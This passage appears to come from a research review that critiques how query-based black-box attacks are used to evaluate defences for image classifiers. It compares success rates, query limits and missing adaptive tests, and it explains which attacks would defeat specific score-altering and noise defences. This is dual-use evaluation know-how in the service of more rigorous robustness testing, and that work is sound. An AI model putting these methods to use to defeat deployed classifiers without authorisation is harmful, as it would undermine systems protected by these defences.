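Researchers first ran into this problem with attackers who have full access to the network. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an ordinary attack, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, although the papers proposing them had attempted adaptive tests.

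Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to work out which part of a defence stops the ordinary attack and to design a new attack that targets that part. They also ask for a consistent loss, meaning that a lower value should indicate that the picture is closer to a wrong label. AAA and the Dashed Line Defense are designed so that the shown margin violates this requirement. Yet Pendulum and the four searches that Fu and colleagues ran all use the shown margin as their loss. An attacker who undoes the defender's formula recovers a consistent loss.

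Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also suggest a check that needs no new attack. A larger perturbation budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the success rate should rise with the budget. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the $\ell_\infty$ budget to 0.1 for Random Logit Scaling with the wide range, the success rate of Bandits fell from 1.56% to 0.52% on ResNet-18 and from 2.70% to 1.73% on VGG-16. So few images were involved that chance may explain part of the drop. But the successes took only 3 to 9 queries on average, so the attack apparently stopped making progress almost at once. The 1.56% therefore shows that Bandits works badly against random scaling, but it is weak evidence of how well the defence resists other attacks.

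### What changes when the attacker has only queries

A robustness figure for black-box attacks means little without a query limit, because the attacker learns about the model only by querying it, whereas an attacker with the weights can compute as many gradients as time allows. Fu and colleagues point out that research on adaptive attacks has often neglected query efficiency, and they consider adaptive black-box attacks largely unexplored.

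A robustness claim also depends on what the attacker knows and which outputs they can see. Dashtbani and colleagues are the most explicit, stating both along with the query limit. Javeri and colleagues specify the outputs and a limit of 1,000 queries, but their threat model doesn't specify whether the attacker knows the defence. A figure obtained under Chen and colleagues' double-blind assumption doesn't apply to an attacker who has read the paper.

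### Which attacks has each defence faced?

The table covers the tests in the papers that proposed or compared these defences. A dash means the attack would serve no purpose. For example, averaging the answers of a fixed rule is useless because they are identical. The last column gives the highest query limit in any adaptive test.

| Defence | Averaging | Reversing direction | Undoing the rule | Loss that ignores scale | Larger perturbation budget | Query limit |
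|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | 100,000 |
| Feature noise | Yes | No | – | – | Yes | 10,000 |
| Output noise | Yes | No | – | – | Yes | 10,000 |
| Random Logit Scaling | Yes | Yes | – | No | Yes | 10,000 |
| AAA | – | Yes | No | – | Yes | 10,000 |
| Dashed Line Defense | – | Yes | No | – | Yes | 2,500 |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | – | Yes | No | – | No | 1,000 |

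None of the three defences from 2026 was tested against the attack that follows most directly from its own formulas. For Random Logit Scaling, that attack uses a loss in which the scaling factor cancels. For the Dashed Line Defense, it solves for the true margin, and for the Gradient Confusion Defense, it compares logarithms of the returned probabilities. Counter-Samples was also not tested against reversing direction, and UniG was not tested against averaging.

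Missing tests also distort comparisons. Fu and colleagues compared the Dashed Line Defense with input noise, but none of their four searches averages the model's answers to repeated queries, which is the obvious way to attack noise. On the WideResNet-50, the lowest accuracy with input noise was 46.4% at a noise level of 0.01 and 53.1% at 0.02, and averaging would probably have lowered both. The 60.9% for the Dashed Line Defense has the same problem, because none of the searches is designed to undo its rule. The comparison therefore doesn't show which defence would hold up better against an attacker who knows how it works.

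### Five success rates for one defence

Even without an adaptive attacker, the published figures for a single defence vary widely. The table lists results for Square Attack against input noise of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, all at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05.

| Test | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashtbani and colleagues, main comparison | 10,000 | 89.84% | 310 |
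| Dashtbani and colleagues, comparison of query limits | 10,000 | 86.39% | 378 |
| Javeri and colleagues, main comparison | 1,000 | 80.52% | 179 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues, comparison of query limits | 1,000 | 76.10% | 164 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues, averaging test with one answer | 1,000 | 56.76% | 48 |

(The two rows on query limits assume that the unnamed attack and network were Square Attack and ResNet-18.)

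Part of the variation probably comes from a change in the denominator. At limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, 22 of the 24 success rates in that comparison are exact multiples of 0.1%, as they would be if the authors divided by all 1,000 images. None of the eight rates at 10,000 queries is such a multiple, and the authors seem to have divided those by the number of images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

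With this noise, the ResNet-18 labels about 948 of 1,000 pictures correctly. A success rate of 86.39% of those pictures is about 819, or 81.9% of the full 1,000. The rate at 5,000 queries was 81.8%, so doubling the limit to 10,000 seems to have barely helped the attacker. The same conversion removes the rise between 5,000 and 10,000 queries for every other defence in the comparison. It also works in reverse, since 761 successes out of 948 pictures is 80.3%, close to the 80.52% that Javeri and colleagues measured at the same limit.

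The conversion doesn't explain the gap between 89.84% and 86.39%, since both figures appear to be based on the smaller number of pictures. For the seven defence settings included in both 10,000-query tests, the two results differ by 0.4 to 5.4 points. A lead of three or four points in one of these tables is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

The 56.76% figure remains unexplained. Successful attacks in that test took only 48 queries on average, compared with 164 and 179 in the other tests with the same limit, so the search seems to have achieved little after the first few dozen queries.

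### Samples and single runs

The choice of test images can also change a result. When Dashtbani and colleagues replaced their 1,000 images with the whole CIFAR-10 test set, Square Attack's success rate against Random Logit Scaling rose by about ten percentage points. This may be partly because some images are much harder to attack than others. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) found that images far from the decision boundary needed more queries whichever attack they used.

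They also tested whether 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, are enough to measure an attack's performance reliably. After comparing results from five such samples drawn at random, they concluded that one sample is enough. This supports the sampling method in Fu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, but the comparison doesn't measure how much a randomised defence or a different random search would change the result.

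In Fu and colleagues' single runs, a gap of less than about four points between two defences with accuracies near 60% could plausibly be due to chance. Dashtbani and colleagues also report no repeated runs of their attacks, but Chen and colleagues repeated their main test of AAA with five seeds.

### Success rate and accuracy under attack

Two papers can also describe the same outcome in ways that suggest different conclusions. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, AAA-linear's accuracy under Square Attack was more than 11 points higher than that of the adversarially trained network. The gap in the attack's success rate was only 3.9 points: Square Attack fooled AAA-linear on 19.0% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack, and the adversarially trained network on 22.9%. Accuracy under attack is more useful to someone choosing a system to deploy because it includes ordinary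 mistakes, while the success rate measures only the attack's effect.

When a defence adds random noise, calculating the attack's success rate from the accuracy under attack takes another step, because the noise itself causes some errors. Fu and colleagues started from pictures that the undefended WideResNet-50 had labelled correctly, but noise of 0.02 reduced its accuracy to 95.8% before any attack. Under ordinary Square Attack, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The attack therefore succeeded on about 44.4% of the pictures that the network still labelled correctly after the noise was added, rather than the 46.7% obtained by subtracting 53.3% from 100%.

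A further problem arises when authors combine several attacks into a worst case. Javeri and colleagues take the higher success rate of averaging and Pendulum, which assumes that the attacker chooses one of them for all pictures. A real attacker could try one and then use the other on the pictures that survived. The combined success rate lies somewhere between the higher of the two rates and their sum:

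| Defence on ViT-B/16 | Higher rate, as published | Sum of both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 30.12% | 54.16% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.19% | 59.74% |
| AAA-sine | 40.53% | 62.47% |

The three ranges overlap so much that the published figures can't show which defence is strongest against an attacker who uses both methods. Counting the pictures that withstood every attack would settle this.

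### How settings decide a ranking

Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that Random Logit Scaling outperforms AAA-sine on every network they tested. They base this on the wide range of factors, 0.5 to 1,000. The narrow range, 0.5 to 10, gives the opposite result for Square Attack:

| Network | AAA-sine | Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.80% | 59.85% | 43.05% |
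| VGG-16 | 27.05% | 34.42% | 21.56% |
| WideResNet-28 | 46.40% | 58.74% | 41.38% |
| ResNet-50 | 57.20% | 59.55% | 48.52% |

Random scaling still does better against SignHunter with the narrow range. The narrow range also distorts confidence less than the wide one, and a defender can't combine the robustness of one range with the score quality of the other.

Published results for AAA-sine also differ. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, SignHunter succeeded on 41.0% of images in Dashtbani and colleagues' test, with a limit of 10,000 queries, and on 23.6% in Javeri and colleagues' test, with a limit of 1,000. The higher limit can't account for the whole gap. Successful attacks in the longer test took 208 queries on average, so at most about 21% of them could have needed more than 1,000. Excluding those would still leave a success rate of at least 32%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in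 the images, the attack settings or the implementation of the defence.

Papers sometimes omit the attack's settings. BruSLeAttack succeeded on 99.07% of pictures against Dashtbani and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 when it could change 10 pixels. Javeri and colleagues report 79.78% for an undefended network of the same type but don't give the number of pixels. They also report that the attack succeeded slightly more often, at 82.9%, when input noise was added as a defence.

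### Is Square Attack a sufficient test?

Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack because, they say, BlackboxBench identifies it as the strongest score-based attack available. But BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, ranks MCG first for both untargeted and targeted attacks, with PRGF close behind. MCG and PRGF both use substitute networks to guide the search. Square Attack was the best of the random-search methods, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients without a substitute.

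Zheng and colleagues' benchmark is large enough to take this ranking seriously. They put 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks into one code base and ran 14,950 evaluations, 988 of them for score-based attacks. They found that attacks guided by substitute models need fewer queries and work better under small perturbation budgets. The best label-only attack, CISA, also uses a substitute model.

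None of the three defence papers from 2026 tests a score-based attack that uses a substitute model. Chen and colleagues tested one, QueryNet, in 2022, and it did far more damage to AAA-linear than Square Attack did. Such attacks are therefore a natural test for any defence that alters the scores. Their success depends on finding a suitable substitute, so leaving them out would be reasonable for a claim limited to attackers who have none.

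Square Attack isn't always the strongest option even for those attackers. The summary ranking in BlackboxBench comes from attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, and a defence can change the order. Dashtbani and colleagues used Zheng and colleagues' code to run three attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 against an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Defence | Square Attack | Bandits | ZO-signSGD |
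|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.52% | 99.47% | 96.67% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 30.08% | 73.75% | 96.22% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 27.77% | 73.73% | 91.48% |
| Output noise | 38.81% | 82.87% | 83.68% |
| Feature noise | 68.38% | 94.48% | 83.71% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 19.11% | 67.83% | 66.76% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 12.29% | 65.83% | 66.23% |

The three attacks are almost equally effective without a defence, but Square Attack is the weakest against every defence in the table. Input noise of 0.01 protects about 70% of the pictures from Square Attack but only 4% from ZO-signSGD, so testing with Square Attack alone would greatly overstate the protection. The order of the attacks can change under the $\ell_\infty$ norm too. Against Random Logit Scaling with the wide range on a WideResNet-28, NES succeeded on 79.63% of pictures and Square Attack on 41.38%. Fu and colleagues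 rejected Bandits and SignHunter as too weak after initial tests, but they don't mention trying NES or ZO-signSGD. Any test of these defences should include both Square Attack and at least one method that estimates gradients.

Robustness figures also depend on the network being attacked. Zheng and colleagues found ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which they attribute to smoother decision boundaries. A defence can therefore look better because it was tested on a newer network, and measuring its contribution requires a comparison with the same network undefended.

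BlackboxBench includes defences applied during training and when the model answers queries. It finds that adversarial examples transfer better between networks trained in the same way. An attacker facing an adversarially trained service should therefore do better with an adversarially trained substitute than with an ordinary one.

### Who ran the tests?

Most comparisons between these defences come from teams proposing a rival method. Dashtbani and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Javeri and colleagues each report that their own defence performed best overall. This doesn't make their measurements wrong, and such teams produced the strongest published attacks on AAA. But each team chose the attacks, settings and query limits for all the defences it compared. BlackboxBench proposes no defence of its own, although its co-author Baoyuan Wu also co-wrote the paper on Random Noise Defense.
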